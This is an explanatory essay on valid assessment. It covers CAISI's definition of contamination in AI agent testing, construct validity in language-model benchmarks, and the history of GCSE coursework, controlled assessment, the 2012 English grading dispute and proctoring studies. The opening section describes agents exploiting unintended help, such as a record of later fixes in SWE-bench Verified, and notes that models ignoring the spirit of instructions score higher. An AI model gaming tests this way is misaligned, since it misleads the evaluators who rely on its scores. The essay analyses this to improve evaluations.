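Even testers who want the highest possible score have to exclude some help. An agent that finds the answers on the web will do very well, but its score will not show how it would handle a problem that nobody has solved. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, defined contamination as solving a task with information that the testers did not intend the agent to have and that would not be available in the real setting they are imitating.

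CAISI's example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents work on old versions of open-source software and repair real faults that programmers have since fixed. Some copies of the software given to agents contained a record of later changes, where an agent could look for the repair. This help was contamination because a programmer facing a new fault has no such record. Reading the manual would not be contamination, because any programmer can do that.

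By this rule, web access may be a necessary part of a test or a source of contamination. CAISI notes that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities on certain tasks. It also warns that overly strict rules may prevent a test from showing what a model could do in practice.

The rule also does not depend on whether the agent meant to cheat. CAISI judges validity by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the instructions said or what the model should have understood. Schools must also consider blame. A pupil who relied in good faith on a model answer from a teacher might not deserve punishment, but the mark would still be misleading. CAISI adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions will score lower than one that does not.

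The rule works only if testers have decided which setting they are imitating. Suppose an agent has to break into a computer through a known weakness and finds a published guide to exploiting it. If the test represents attacks on neglected machines, the guide is realistic help, because real attackers can read it too. But the guide is contamination if the test represents the discovery of new weaknesses, even though the transcript could be identical.

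Testers who want to isolate one component of an ability may have to make the conditions less realistic on purpose. A GCSE English exam that imitated office work would allow a spell-checker, but the actual exam excluded it because spelling was part of what it was meant to measure. CAISI's rule suits tests meant to predict how a system will perform in use, while tests of a single component need a narrower rule.

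### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Many benchmark designers have not explained what their scores mean. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did. Most defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review depended on judgement, and two experts coding the same article agreed only moderately. It also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at the main conferences.

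Bean and colleagues advised designers to measure the chosen ability and nothing else. One of their examples was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers wanted to test reasoning, but a model could reason correctly and then get a multiplication wrong, so they gave their own model a calculator. This removed an irrelevant difficulty and made the score a better measure of reasoning. But other testers might not supply a calculator, and then two models' scores could differ because of the test conditions. Bean and colleagues preferred to build the calculation into the benchmark, for example by letting the model answer with a formula that the scoring software evaluates.

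Their other mathematical example is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Some testers reuse its questions for AI models. Bean and colleagues warned that good results on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The ban made sense for the pupils, but it narrowed the range of problems that the questions cover.

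Bean and colleagues suggested that when a task needs a skill the designers do not want to measure, they could test that skill separately and adjust the score. This is close to QCA's idea of measuring support and allowing for it, but it is an advantage that testers can rerun a model under different conditions, whereas a pupil who has written an essay with help cannot write it afresh without that help.

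Researchers can also check a benchmark against other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard checks. Scores from different tests of the same ability should agree closely with each other (convergent validity) and less closely with scores from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks. The same checks could help show what a search tool contributes to a score. Suppose models take a history benchmark with web access, and their scores agree more closely with their scores on an unrelated web-search test than with their scores on a history test taken without the web. The history benchmark would then probably be measuring search more than knowledge of history.

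## What teachers and the regulator reported, and what replaced controlled assessment

Ofqual concluded in 2013 that controlled assessment had made some teachers more confident that pupils had done their own work, but had stopped some tasks from testing the skills they were meant to. It had surveyed teachers, issued a public call for evidence and had subject experts review the system. Language teachers were the most critical, while most English teachers thought the system fair. Ofqual then restricted non-exam assessment, the official term for anything other than a timed written exam, to work that no exam could validly assess. English moved to exams alone from 2015, and history and geography did so later.

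### Surveys of teachers, 2006 to 2012

Few teachers had asked for closer supervision before QCA proposed it. In May 2006, pollsters working for QCA telephoned 700 heads of subject or department in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 100 in each of seven areas: business studies, English, geography, history, modern languages, music and religious studies. Ipsos' *Teachers' Views On GCSE Coursework* reports overall support for coursework, and only 22% of the English teachers thought that pupils should do it under supervision. According to Tes, 51% of the whole sample strongly opposed removing coursework from their subject. Tes' *QCA moves to stop cheats* reports that only 7% said pupils did not benefit from it. The main complaint was workload, with 65% naming the burden of marking. Heads of department had an interest in defending their results, so their answers are probably better evidence about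 workload than about cheating.

Ipsos MORI ran a second telephone survey for Ofqual in June and July 2011, after two years of controlled assessment. It covered just over 800 teachers of nine subjects: business, design and technology, French, geography, history, ICT and the three English GCSEs. Ofqual later reported that most supported the idea and thought it tested different skills from an exam, but teachers disagreed about how easy it was to run. Garner (2011), in *Crackdown on exam cheats is unworkable, say teachers*, gave figures for the three subjects with the most complaints.

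| Subject | Thought it gave a fair assessment | Reported difficulty putting it into practice |
|---|---|---|
| French | 55% | 54% |
| Geography | 77% | 53% |
| History | 74% | 46% |
| All nine subjects | 75% | About 40% |

Geography teachers found controlled assessment about as hard to run as French teachers did, yet far more of them thought it fair. The doubts about fairness in French therefore probably had little to do with timetables. If Ipsos MORI divided its interviews evenly, each subject had only about 90 teachers, so any one figure could be wrong by around ten percentage points. The difference between geography and history may be due to chance, but the French figure is too far below the average for chance to explain it. In the English GCSEs, between 76% and 86% of teachers thought the assessment fair.

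Across the nine subjects, 42% of teachers named timing as a drawback, more than named any other, according to HuffPost UK's *New GCSE Controlled Assessments Hindering Children's Learning, Says Ofqual*. Even so, only one teacher in eight wanted to go back to coursework, though among French teachers it was one in five.

*The effects of the change from coursework to controlled assessment in GCSEs* (Crisp and Green, 2012) reports questionnaire responses from 346 teachers of six subjects and 162 exams officers, who handle a school's exam administration. Most of the teachers thought the risk of plagiarism had fallen or stayed the same, which is weak evidence of improvement because it includes those who saw no change. Two-thirds said controlled assessment had affected how they taught, and about 60% said it had affected what pupils learned. These findings were provisional. A summary of the same study,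 Cambridge Assessment's *Teachers like internal assessment but Controlled Assessment is flawed* (2012), said the controls had partly succeeded in making teachers more confident that pupils' work was their own, but concluded that the lost teaching time, timetable problems and added stress outweighed this gain.

Teachers also became less sure of the grades. In late 2011, pollsters telephoned 500 teachers of GCSEs and A-levels in England, one per school, for a regular survey described by Ofqual (2012). The share who thought all or most of their pupils had received the right GCSE grade fell from 86% the year before to 77%. Concern about controlled assessment was the most common reason for doubt, according to Tes' *By the numbers* (2012).

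### Ofqual's call for evidence

In June 2012 Ofqual invited anyone to send in views on controlled assessment. It received 510 responses in four weeks, 458 of them from schools, colleges or their teachers. Some respondents skipped questions, so the table shows how many answered each question.

| Subject of the question | Answers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| What pupils have to demonstrate | 490 | 34% said research or project skills; 27% said memorising and reproducing prepared work |
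| Assessment of subject skills | 489 | 35% thought it had improved; 65% did not |
| Confidence in authenticity | 486 | 39% had more; 16% saw no effect; 21% had less |
| Causes of concern | 483 | 52% said it took too much time |
| Skills that exams cannot assess | 452 | 25% thought exams could assess most of the skills |
| How well each stage worked | 198 | 57% liked the types of task; 76% had problems with running the sessions; 63% were negative about marking |
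| Effects on teaching | 249 | Of those who commented on breadth and depth, 73% thought it did not encourage them |

The respondents chose to take part, and Ofqual warned that they might be the people with the strongest views. These percentages therefore cannot show what teachers in general thought, but the answers are useful for working out what went wrong.

Half of the respondents who had become more confident in authenticity added a caveat, so only about 20% of all respondents reported a gain without reservations. That is roughly as many as the 21% who had lost confidence.

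Ipsos MORI's *Controlled Assessment in Modern Foreign Languages* (2012) suggests one reason why controlled assessment could make teachers less confident, despite the supervision. Some language teachers had previously entered their pupils for a final exam instead of coursework, so they had not had to worry about help at home. Under controlled assessment their pupils could prepare at home, so plagiarism was a new problem for these teachers.

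### Essays learned by heart

Ofqual commissioned this study of languages because French teachers had been so critical in the 2011 survey. Ipsos MORI interviewed 35 teachers and representatives of all five exam boards, then held focus groups with another 28 teachers in Belfast, Cardiff, London and Manchester. The researchers looked for a range of opinion, and the focus groups included 12 people who had found controlled assessment easy to run and 14 who had found it difficult. A study of this kind can show how a problem arose, but not how common it was.

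Language pupils knew the writing task in advance and usually had one or two weeks of formal preparation. Most teachers let them do part of this preparation at home because they couldn't spare the lesson time. Many pupils wrote an essay, memorised it and reproduced it in a supervised session of about an hour, with only brief planning notes. One teacher described telling pupils to learn 200 words of French and write them out again. The teacher thought the task tested their "ability to learn French" rather than their ability to write it.

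Even when supervision worked as intended, it might not show who had composed the essay. A supervisor could take away a pupil's phone and notes, but the pupil could still write out a memorised text. One teacher suspected that some pupils had asked somebody else to write their text and said they "might be lying through their back teeth to me", but there was no way to prove it.

Marks now depended partly on pupils' memory, which the assessment was not meant to measure. Messick called this kind of effect construct-irrelevant variance. The need to memorise also affected teaching, because controlled assessment carried 60% of the marks in languages. Teachers concentrated on the topics of the next task and on stock phrases they expected to earn high marks. Some later found gaps in the grammar of pupils who went on to A-level. Weaker pupils often struggled to memorise long passages, though a few teachers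 thought these pupils did better than they would have in an exam, because they knew in advance what they would be asked.

The exam board OCR told Ofqual about more favourable early findings from research by Cambridge Assessment, which owns it. These suggested that the tasks allowed pupils to produce language spontaneously and reuse grammar in new contexts. Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' complaints, which its own subject experts supported. The experts had found pupils relying on large chunks of language learned during preparation time.

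Some teachers wanted to drop the preparation and let pupils use reference materials while they wrote. AQA, another exam board, proposed an unseen writing task with a dictionary. Both ideas would have made it harder to prepare an answer in advance but allowed more help during the task, which was almost the reverse of the existing rules.

Science had a similar problem. Teachers could see some tasks early and have pupils practise almost the same investigation, so the assessment became mainly a test of recall. Biology had few suitable topics, which made the tasks easier to predict. In the call for evidence, 14% of respondents reported that teachers gave unlimited help with preparation and often ran nearly identical tasks in class.

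### Rules that schools read differently

The controls also depended on distinctions that teachers could not draw reliably. In some subjects, pupils could bring notes into a high-control session but not an essay plan. A list of points in a sensible order is both notes and a plan, and Ofqual accepted that people would find it hard to agree on the difference. A strict teacher might confiscate a page that a teacher at another school would allow.

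In languages, AQA banned conjugated verbs from planning notes, while the other four exam boards allowed them. The boards also had different rules for pupils who had missed a session and needed a new task. One teacher's board had confirmed that rewording the old task was enough, but at least one board required a completely different one. More widely, an evaluation for the Department for Education found that boards had often interpreted Ofqual's regulations differently, and that practice varied both between and within schools.

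More detailed guidance did not solve this. Ofqual told the boards to review their instructions in 2011, and JCQ published a revised handbook in September 2012, but teachers still found the rules ambiguous. One had complained on an internet forum about a rule against intervening once a session had begun, asking "How do we decide when a CA session starts?" and whether teachers could still speak to pupils in the corridor or the dining hall. Ofqual concluded that guidance could never cover every situation.

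Respondents to the call for evidence described schools that unfairly helped their pupils by allowing redrafting, falsifying data, giving too much individual feedback or setting mock assessments very close to the real task. A language teacher had heard of colleagues who gave out the title before the half-term holiday, which gave pupils an extra week to prepare. Schools that applied the rules strictly put their own pupils at a disadvantage, and Ofqual found growing suspicion between schools. Ofqual thought the pressure on schools was greatest where results counted towards league tables, and it had found widespread over-marking in English in 2012.

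John Blake, a former history teacher who had moved to the think tank Policy Exchange, welcomed the end of the system. In *Why we shouldn’t mourn the loss of controlled assessment*, he called it "an unpleasant ethical challenge to all teachers". Teachers had to supervise and mark work that others would use to judge them, with little outside oversight.

### Skills that the tasks no longer tested

One reason for assessing English outside exams was that writers redraft their work. Controlled assessment limited the time pupils could spend on a piece and the feedback they could get on a draft, which made outside help less likely but left little opportunity to redraft. An English teacher in a focus group for AQA described pupils asking "What about this?" when the teacher was not allowed to answer. Respondents to Ofqual's call for evidence thought this left pupils less well prepared for A-level.

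In geography and history, markers could judge students' research only from the finished report, as they had with coursework. Ofqual thought the strict separation of research from supervised writing had made this weakness more obvious.

Seven experts in each subject compared coursework from 2009 with controlled assessment from 2011 to see what pupils had demonstrated. The 2011 samples were small, at 29 pieces of work in geography and 17 in history. In geography, the experts found signs of teacher-led planning at every level of ability, including school-supplied questionnaires. Pupils usually had one day to collect data, shared the results and had little time for anything except what they were told to do. No pupil showed high-level skill in identifying a geographical question or planning an investigation, and part of the mark therefore reflected how well the school had organised the trip.

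The Royal Geographical Society's *Review of controlled assessment*, based partly on a focus group of 20 expert teachers, described how fieldwork had narrowed. One of the teachers had previously offered pupils a wide choice of topics and research methods. Under controlled assessment this variety became "a distraction", because pupils needed only a small range of skills to do well.

In history, the experts thought controlled assessment tested historical communication better than the written papers, since pupils could write at greater length and take their time. It also let pupils investigate a question through sources in a way that the exams did not. But the task should also have tested interpretation, which means explaining why people have represented the same events differently, and even pupils with high marks showed very little of it.

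In the sciences, help from classmates during the uncontrolled data collection could make the supervised analysis easier without anyone breaking a rule. Pearson Edexcel pointed out that a pupil with messy data had a more demanding analysis to write than one who had collected clean data, perhaps in a group led by an abler pupil.

As the controls tightened, some tasks also became more like exams. Ofqual's experts found schools using controlled assessment in art and design as "an opportunity to practise for the exam". Such a task repeats what the exam already measures but takes up many more hours of lessons.

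### The cost in lessons and administration

Pupils had done coursework at home in the evenings, and controlled assessment moved much of this work into the school day. Geography teachers told the Royal Geographical Society that they had lost between 10 hours and half a term of lessons. Some thought the time was well spent on weaker pupils, who had previously missed deadlines, lost work or produced very little.

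Absence caused particular problems. A pupil who fell ill while writing an essay at home could finish it later, but one who missed a supervised session needed another session, another supervisor and perhaps a new task. In one language focus group, a teacher asked whether a disabled pupil with frequent hospital appointments really had to keep starting again. Schools also had to provide extra time, a computer or a scribe at every session for pupils who needed them. They had to find enough computers for whole classes, and subjects competed for them.

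AQA's *Findings from focus groups* (Tremain, 2011) reported that controlled conditions were manageable in a single subject but caused serious logistical problems when several subjects needed them. Teachers also felt they had not received enough support with the change. The study was small and recommended further research with a wider range of teachers.

### The case for keeping it

Many teachers who disliked the details of controlled assessment still wanted some assessment outside exams. In Crisp and Green's survey, over 70% considered it important or very important to have some form of assessment within the school. In the 2011 survey, whose respondents had not volunteered in order to complain, 79% of English literature teachers said controlled assessment tested different skills from the final exam, and three-quarters of all the teachers thought it was fair.

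Some language teachers liked designing tasks around a film or a period of history, and some praised the new speaking tests as less daunting than the old oral exams. Others thought assessment in stages made languages more attractive to pupils. Several geography teachers reported that controlled assessment was becoming less troublesome as schools got used to it.

These opinions are compatible with most of the criticisms. A history teacher could think the final essay fairly reflected a pupil's work and still regret the lesson time it took up. But teachers have little way of knowing whether other schools follow the same rules, so their confidence that the assessment was fair is little evidence that marks were comparable across the country.

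### Ofqual's four principles

Ofqual decided against simply replacing controlled assessment with exams in every subject, because no written paper can assess a dance or a sculpture. It adopted four principles for reformed GCSEs:

1. A subject should have non-exam assessment only if no exam can validly test one of its essential parts.
2. It must balance valid assessment of those essentials with sound assessment practice and manageability. Schools should teach some skills even if no one can assess them properly for a grade.
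3. The arrangements, including the share of the marks, should fit the subject. Ofqual saw no good reason for making every subject choose between 0%, 25% and 60%.
4. Outside pressures should not easily distort the results. Where a subject matters a great deal in school league tables, the certificate should report the teacher-assessed part separately from the grade.

In 2006 QCA had wanted the most valid form of assessment for each learning outcome, so coursework could be used where it was a better test than an exam. Ofqual's first principle ruled out coursework wherever an exam was a valid test, even if coursework was a better one.

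Ofqual objected to extended work in the other subjects because league tables and targets distorted this kind of assessment and made it less valid. It wrote that in an ideal world qualifications could include longer pieces, or work done without the pressure of an exam. A country that put less weight on GCSE results might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Ofqual applied the principles to existing subjects and placed art, music, drama, languages, geography and the sciences among those that would always need some non-exam assessment. English, history, business and ICT looked suitable for exams alone. Almost everyone agreed that fieldwork was essential to geography, but the exam boards disagreed about whether anyone could assess it properly. AQA argued that a written paper would become predictable and would not guarantee that pupils had done fieldwork. Edexcel thought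 that neither exams nor teachers could assess the practical part reliably, but that an exam could test data analysis.

### What replaced it

The reformed GCSEs in English and mathematics began in September 2015, and other subjects followed from 2016. English moved to 100% exams, as OCR's *New look GCSEs* explains, with spoken language reported separately from the grade. History also became exam-only.

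Geography and the sciences also lost controlled assessment, even though Ofqual had earlier placed them in the group that needed non-exam assessment. Pupils still do fieldwork and experiments, and the written papers include questions about them. Teachers had told the Royal Geographical Society that pupils might learn to pass a fieldwork exam without leaving the classroom. The new exams avoid the problems of authenticity and unequal help, but they can test only what pupils write about fieldwork, not how well they do it.

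In languages, pupils now do their writing in an exam, without knowing the questions in advance, while speaking remains a non-exam assessment. Non-exam assessment still counts for much more in the practical subjects, making up all of the marks in art and design, 60% in drama and music, and half in design and technology.

A-level science adopted a compromise. Teachers assess practical work directly, and the certificate reports the result, either a pass or "not classified", separately from the main grade (Leech, 2020). Marking the practical work too generously therefore cannot raise a pupil's main grade.

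### AI and the next reform

In 2005, QCA was worried about coursework websites and help from parents. Now any pupil with an internet connection can have a chatbot write an essay in seconds, and the text need not match anything a teacher could find online. JCQ issued guidance on this in 2023. Pupils could use AI only where the conditions of the assessment allowed the internet, and they had to show that the final work was the product of their own independent thinking. They also had to name the tool, give the date, keep a copy of their questions and its answers, and explain how they had used them. Even if a pupil declared the help, they got no credit for meeting a criterion if the AI had done the work.

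Under controlled assessment, teachers recorded extra help on a form. These rules also require a record of help, but the pupil now has to supply it. The system therefore relies on pupils to be honest even when honesty could lose them marks. A pupil who declares that a chatbot wrote two paragraphs may lose marks that they would have kept by saying nothing, unless a teacher noticed.

In November 2026 Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned that pupils who used AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A-level, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). On the same day Ofqual published its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), which also dealt with the misuse of wearable technology.

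Meanwhile the government was preparing another set of GCSEs. Its Curriculum and Assessment Review recommended in November 2025 that exams remain the main form of assessment, but that pupils spend at least 10% less time in them. Ofqual was wary of letting this lead to more coursework. Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that plans for written coursework in the reformed qualifications would face "far more scrutiny".

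On 30 November 2026 the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, set out the government's policy for the reforms in the Department for Education's *Letter to Ofqual* (2026). Ofqual (2026) opened a consultation the same day on how to assess GCSEs taught from September 2029. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026) covers subjects including English, geography, the sciences, art and design, and a new GCSE in natural history. The consultation was still open in early December, and Ofqual had not made final decisions on how much non-exam assessment these subjects would have.

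## Marks from supervised and unsupervised work compared

Teachers disagreed about whether supervision made marks more trustworthy, and some of their beliefs can be checked against score data. Pupils usually did better in coursework than in written exams, and people score slightly higher on ability tests, on average, when nobody supervises them. But the tasks, the markers and the grade boundaries (the lowest marks for each grade) often differed too, so these gaps do not measure the effect of outside help alone. Marking and grade boundaries were the main problems in the biggest dispute over controlled assessment, which concerned GCSE English in 2012.

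### English results before and after 1994

Starting with the 1994 results, new rules cut coursework to 40% of the marks in English, ending the coursework-only courses that about two-thirds of 16-year-olds had been taking. QCA found that the share of A* to C grades rose from 57.0% in 1993 to 58.4% in 1994, although many people had feared that national results would suffer. Girls' lead over boys also widened, which people who thought coursework favoured girls would not have expected.

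Mathematics coursework was optional until 1990, compulsory from 1991 to 1993, and optional again from 1994, but the national results show no obvious jump at either change. QCA concluded that a future change in the amount of coursework might have very little effect on overall results.

That was a reasonable forecast, but pass rates are poor evidence about help. Exam boards set grade boundaries after marking, and in the 1990s examiners used the previous year's results as a guide, according to Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012). If pupils scored lower in exams than in coursework, examiners could lower the boundaries until about as many got a C as before. The syllabus and the pupils also changed between 1993 and 1994, and about a third of pupils had not been on the coursework-only courses.

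The national pass rate could also stay the same while individual pupils' grades changed, for example if 10,000 pupils lost a C because nobody could help them in an exam and another 10,000 gained one because they write well under pressure. To detect such changes, researchers would need marks for the same pupils under both conditions.

### Coursework and exams in the same GCSE

AQA's English results from 2011, the last year of coursework in the subject, come closer to this. Pupils took either the foundation tier, where C was the highest grade, or the more difficult higher tier. The table shows how many reached at least a C on each part.

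| Part of the GCSE | Share of marks | Foundation tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking and listening coursework | 20% | 70.9% | 98.7% |
| Written coursework | 20% | 56.2% | 97.1% |
| First written paper | 30% | 4.4% | 66.6% |
| Second written paper | 30% | 4.5% | 75.9% |

On the foundation tier, 71% of pupils reached a C in speaking and listening and 56% in written coursework, but only about 5% did on the written papers. Teachers and pupils could not see this pattern because AQA did not issue separate grades for each part. It added up the marks, so a pupil could miss a C on both papers and still get one overall.

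Speaking is a different skill from writing, so some difference between marks for the two is unsurprising. The gap between written coursework and written papers is harder to justify, and Ofqual called the imbalance "implausible". Help from parents and teachers could have caused part of it. But pupils also had more time for coursework, their own teachers marked it, and its grade boundaries had hardly changed for years. AQA's figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

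Coursework marks also tended to bunch near the top of the range, while exam marks were more spread out. Ofqual found the same pattern under controlled assessment in geography and French. Bunched marks do less to separate candidates, whatever the component's official weight. Suppose coursework carries 40% of the final mark and the exam 60%, both marked out of 100. If coursework marks run from 80 to 90 and exam marks from 30 to 80, the gap between the best and worst candidates is worth 4 final marks on coursework (40% of 10) and 30 on the exam (60% of 50), so the exam decides most of the ranking. On AQA's higher tier, at least 97% of pupils got at least a C on coursework, so it could hardly help to separate C pupils from D pupils.

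Small differences in marking also matter more when marks are bunched. If 1,000 pupils are spread evenly over 50 marks, three extra marks move a pupil ahead of about 60 others. If they are spread evenly over only 10 marks, three extra marks move the pupil ahead of about 300.

In 2012, the first year of results from controlled assessment in English, AQA's figures were more even. On the written papers, 10% of foundation-tier pupils and 66% of higher-tier pupils reached a C. In the written controlled assessment, which had no tiers, 74% reached a C in English Language and 29% in English, the course that weaker pupils usually took. The exam boards had tried to balance the parts of the new courses, so these figures are not good evidence that supervision had removed outside help.

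### The 2012 GCSE English dispute

Controlled assessment made up 60% of the new English courses. Pupils could take the courses in separate units in January or June, provided they left at least 40% of the assessment until the end. The boards published the grade boundaries after each sitting, so for the first time a teacher could work out how many more marks a pupil needed for a C.

A C in English mattered to schools as well as pupils, because the main league table measure counted pupils with at least five Cs, including English and mathematics. Many schools tracked every pupil's marks and gave extra help to those near the C boundary. Once a pupil's C in English looked safe, some schools moved the extra help to mathematics.

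The national share of A* to C grades fell from 65.4% to 63.9% in the results published on 23 August 2012. Ofqual attributed most of the fall to changes in who had entered, such as the absence of about 23,000 pupils from independent and selective schools, and estimated a like-for-like fall of only 0.3 percentage points. But a significant minority of schools had large rises or falls, and some pupils whose teachers had thought a C was safe got a D.

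The boundaries for a C had risen sharply since January in several units. The table's figures come from the High Court's judgment in the legal case that followed, *LB Lewisham & Ors v AQA, Edexcel, Ofqual & Ors* (2013).

| Unit | Marked by | C in January | C in June | Maximum mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQA foundation written paper | Examiners | 43 | 53 | 80 |
| AQA speaking and listening | Teachers | 25 | 28 | 45 |
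| AQA written controlled assessment (English) | Teachers | 51 | 54 | 90 |
| Edexcel foundation written paper | Examiners | 66 | 74 | 96 |
| Edexcel unit 3 controlled assessment | Teachers | 55 | 65 | 96 |

Schools expected grade boundaries on written papers to move somewhat, because an easier paper needs a higher boundary. But the controlled assessment tasks were the same in January and June. On Edexcel's tasks, 55 marks earned a C in January but fell ten marks short of one in June.

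### How known boundaries influenced marking

Ofqual blamed much of the rise in the controlled assessment grade boundaries on generous marking by teachers. Some of its evidence came from an AQA English Language unit where a C had required 43 marks in January. In June, AQA found five schools, with a total of 767 pupils, where 69 pupils scored exactly 43 and nobody scored 42. AQA chose these schools as examples, so they cannot show how common the practice was.

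In a broader analysis, Ofqual looked at pupils who had already taken the written paper, nearly half of the entry at each board it examined. It compared each pupil's controlled assessment points with the number that pupil needed for a C, assuming that the January boundaries still applied. For example, if a C required 180 points in total, a pupil with 80 from the paper would need 100 from controlled assessment.

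AQA's English Language results had several peaks, comfortably inside the grades that pupils needed, and its English results had one peak, at grade C. If teachers had ignored pupils' individual targets, there would be no reason for pupils to cluster just above them. The patterns at Edexcel and OCR were similar but less clear, because those boards had fewer pupils. When Ofqual redrew AQA's charts with the June boundaries, many more pupils fell just short.

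Ofqual did not apply the same analysis to another board, WJEC, because WJEC had published no earlier boundaries for these units. The comparison would have been useful because, if WJEC's pupils had also clustered around their targets, knowledge of the January boundaries could not fully explain the clustering.

Teachers could have produced the peaks without changing any marks, by helping each pupil until the work was good enough. But an Edexcel moderator found evidence of altered marking. In some cases the teacher's written comments were accurate, but the mark was just high enough for a grade under the old boundaries.

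Moderation did little to stop this, because the usual tolerance of 6% could allow up to six extra marks per pupil in some units. About 95% of AQA's schools in English Language and 92% in English passed moderation. When AQA checked a random sample of these schools, their marks tended to be higher than the moderators'. Moderators also checked one unit at a time, so they could not see when a pupil's total had landed just above a grade boundary. For speaking and listening, there was usually no recording to check.

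Knowing the pass mark can influence how teachers mark even when much less is at stake. In 2012, schools in England gave six-year-olds a new phonics check, and teachers knew beforehand that the pass mark was 32. More than 40,000 children scored 32, but fewer than 10,000 scored 31. Supervising the child does not prevent this distortion, because it comes from the marker.

### The court case

Generous marking by teachers cannot explain every change in the boundaries. AQA's written paper, which examiners marked, had one of the largest rises. The January boundaries were also based on little evidence. Only 1,231 pupils submitted AQA's written controlled assessment in English that month, compared with about 97,000 in June. Exam boards predicted results from pupils' tests at the end of primary school, but these predictions were unreliable for small groups taking one unit early. Some examiners who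 thought they were being harsh in January were probably being generous.

The ten-mark rise in the grade C boundary for Edexcel's unit 3 is weak evidence about how teachers marked. Edexcel's own moderator thought schools were marking speaking and listening accurately, and wanted to keep the boundary at 55. But that would have produced many more Cs than predicted, so the examiners recommended 65. A senior officer tried to reduce this to 62, and Ofqual refused. According to the minutes, the chair of examiners described the unit as "our means of manipulating the stats". The High Court nevertheless accepted that Edexcel's staff believed there were good reasons for the change, including inflated speaking and listening marks across the exam boards as a whole.

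More than 150 councils, schools, teachers and pupils took AQA, Edexcel and Ofqual to court. According to Channel 4 News, they claimed that about 10,000 pupils had missed a C because of the new boundaries. Their barrister called the outcome "a statistical fix". The claimants argued that pupils taking the same course in the same year should face the same standard, and wanted the June work regraded with the January boundaries.

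The exam boards and Ofqual replied that the June pupils had received the right grades and that some January pupils had received higher grades than they deserved. They argued that repeating the mistake would be unfair to pupils in other years. Ofqual had looked at pupils who took AQA's foundation paper in January and submitted controlled assessment in June. It calculated that 85% of them would have got a C with the January boundaries for controlled assessment, compared with about 65% of English candidates the year before.

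In February 2013 the judges dismissed the claims. They agreed that the January pupils had been luckier, but saw "no obvious or right answer" to who should bear the unfairness, and held that Ofqual was entitled to put consistency between years first. They accepted that some teachers had marked leniently to get pupils over the boundary, but thought the better information available in June was a more important reason for the change. They attributed the unfairness to the design of the qualification, which let pupils take units at different times and made the boundaries public after each sitting.

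Many teachers found Ofqual's account insulting. One English teacher, writing in CfEY's *Cries from the classroom* (2012), described a department that had spent hours checking its marks against the board's examples and had warned pupils that boundaries could change. AQA had not adjusted the department's marks, which gave the teachers no reason to think anything was wrong, although the 6% tolerance meant the marks could still have been inaccurate. Others asked whether Ofqual could fairly investigate a system it regulated.

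Pupils in England could resit in November. In Wales, the regulator ordered WJEC to regrade its English Language results, and about 2,300 pupils got higher grades. Ofqual then tightened the tolerance for written controlled assessment and had the boards grade the January and June 2013 units together, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *2012 GCSE English Results* (2013). The government also ended the system of separate units.

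### Supervised and unsupervised tests

Studies outside the GCSE have compared supervised and unsupervised tests more directly. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. Scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher in unproctored (unsupervised) tests (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, that is a difference of three marks.

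The paper attributes the difference to cheating. The difference was smaller on tests whose answers were hard to find online, which fits cheating better than nervousness. Being watched can make people nervous, which might lower supervised scores, but nervousness should affect most kinds of question.

An average rise of three marks would leave the ranking unchanged if everyone gained three, but not if one person in ten gained 30 and nobody else gained anything. A 2018 preprint of the same analysis therefore also compared rankings, although only five of the studies, with 1,280 participants, had the necessary data. The correlation between supervised and unsupervised results was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.38 to 0.78.

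Steger and colleagues described this as a considerable change in ranking. But people's rankings also differ somewhat between two supervised tests, so 0.58 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) provides one, using about 2,000 students on 18 courses at an American university. These students had taken supervised exams in person before COVID-19 closed the university halfway through the spring term of 2020, and they took their later exams online without supervision.

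Students' scores in the two halves of the term had a correlation of 0.59 when the later exams were online, compared with 0.74 when all the exams were in person. The earlier exams therefore explained about 35% of the variance in later scores when the later exams were online, and about 55% when they were in person. This suggests that the online exams ranked students less accurately, though still far better than chance. For the nine courses with data from both kinds of term, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.74, a difference that chance could explain.

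Chan and Ahn also looked for signs of cheating. They reasoned that students who had done badly in person would have the most reason to cheat, so these students' online scores should be unexpectedly high. They found no such pattern and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. But this check could miss cheating that was equally common among strong and weak students. Such cheating would lower the correlation without giving weak students a particular advantage.

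Chan and Ahn considered students' ranking more important than their average score, because a lecturer can correct inflated scores by raising the grade cutoffs or setting harder questions. Those corrections do not help when an exam has to show whether a particular student has learned enough to pass. Changing a grade boundary can also cause a lot of trouble when people have planned around the old one, as happened with GCSE English.

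Both studies used data from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Steger and colleagues suggested keeping unsupervised tests for questions that are hard to look up. That advice is less useful now that a chatbot can work out an answer that is not on any web page.

A later experiment, *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, compared 74 people supervised by webcam with two unsupervised groups, one of 75 people and one of 77 who had refused to use a webcam. Supervision made no significant overall difference to scores, but its effect varied between tests. The tests of reasoning, processing speed and creative thinking measured ability in the same way across the groups, but the memory test, on which people could cheat by writing things down, did not.

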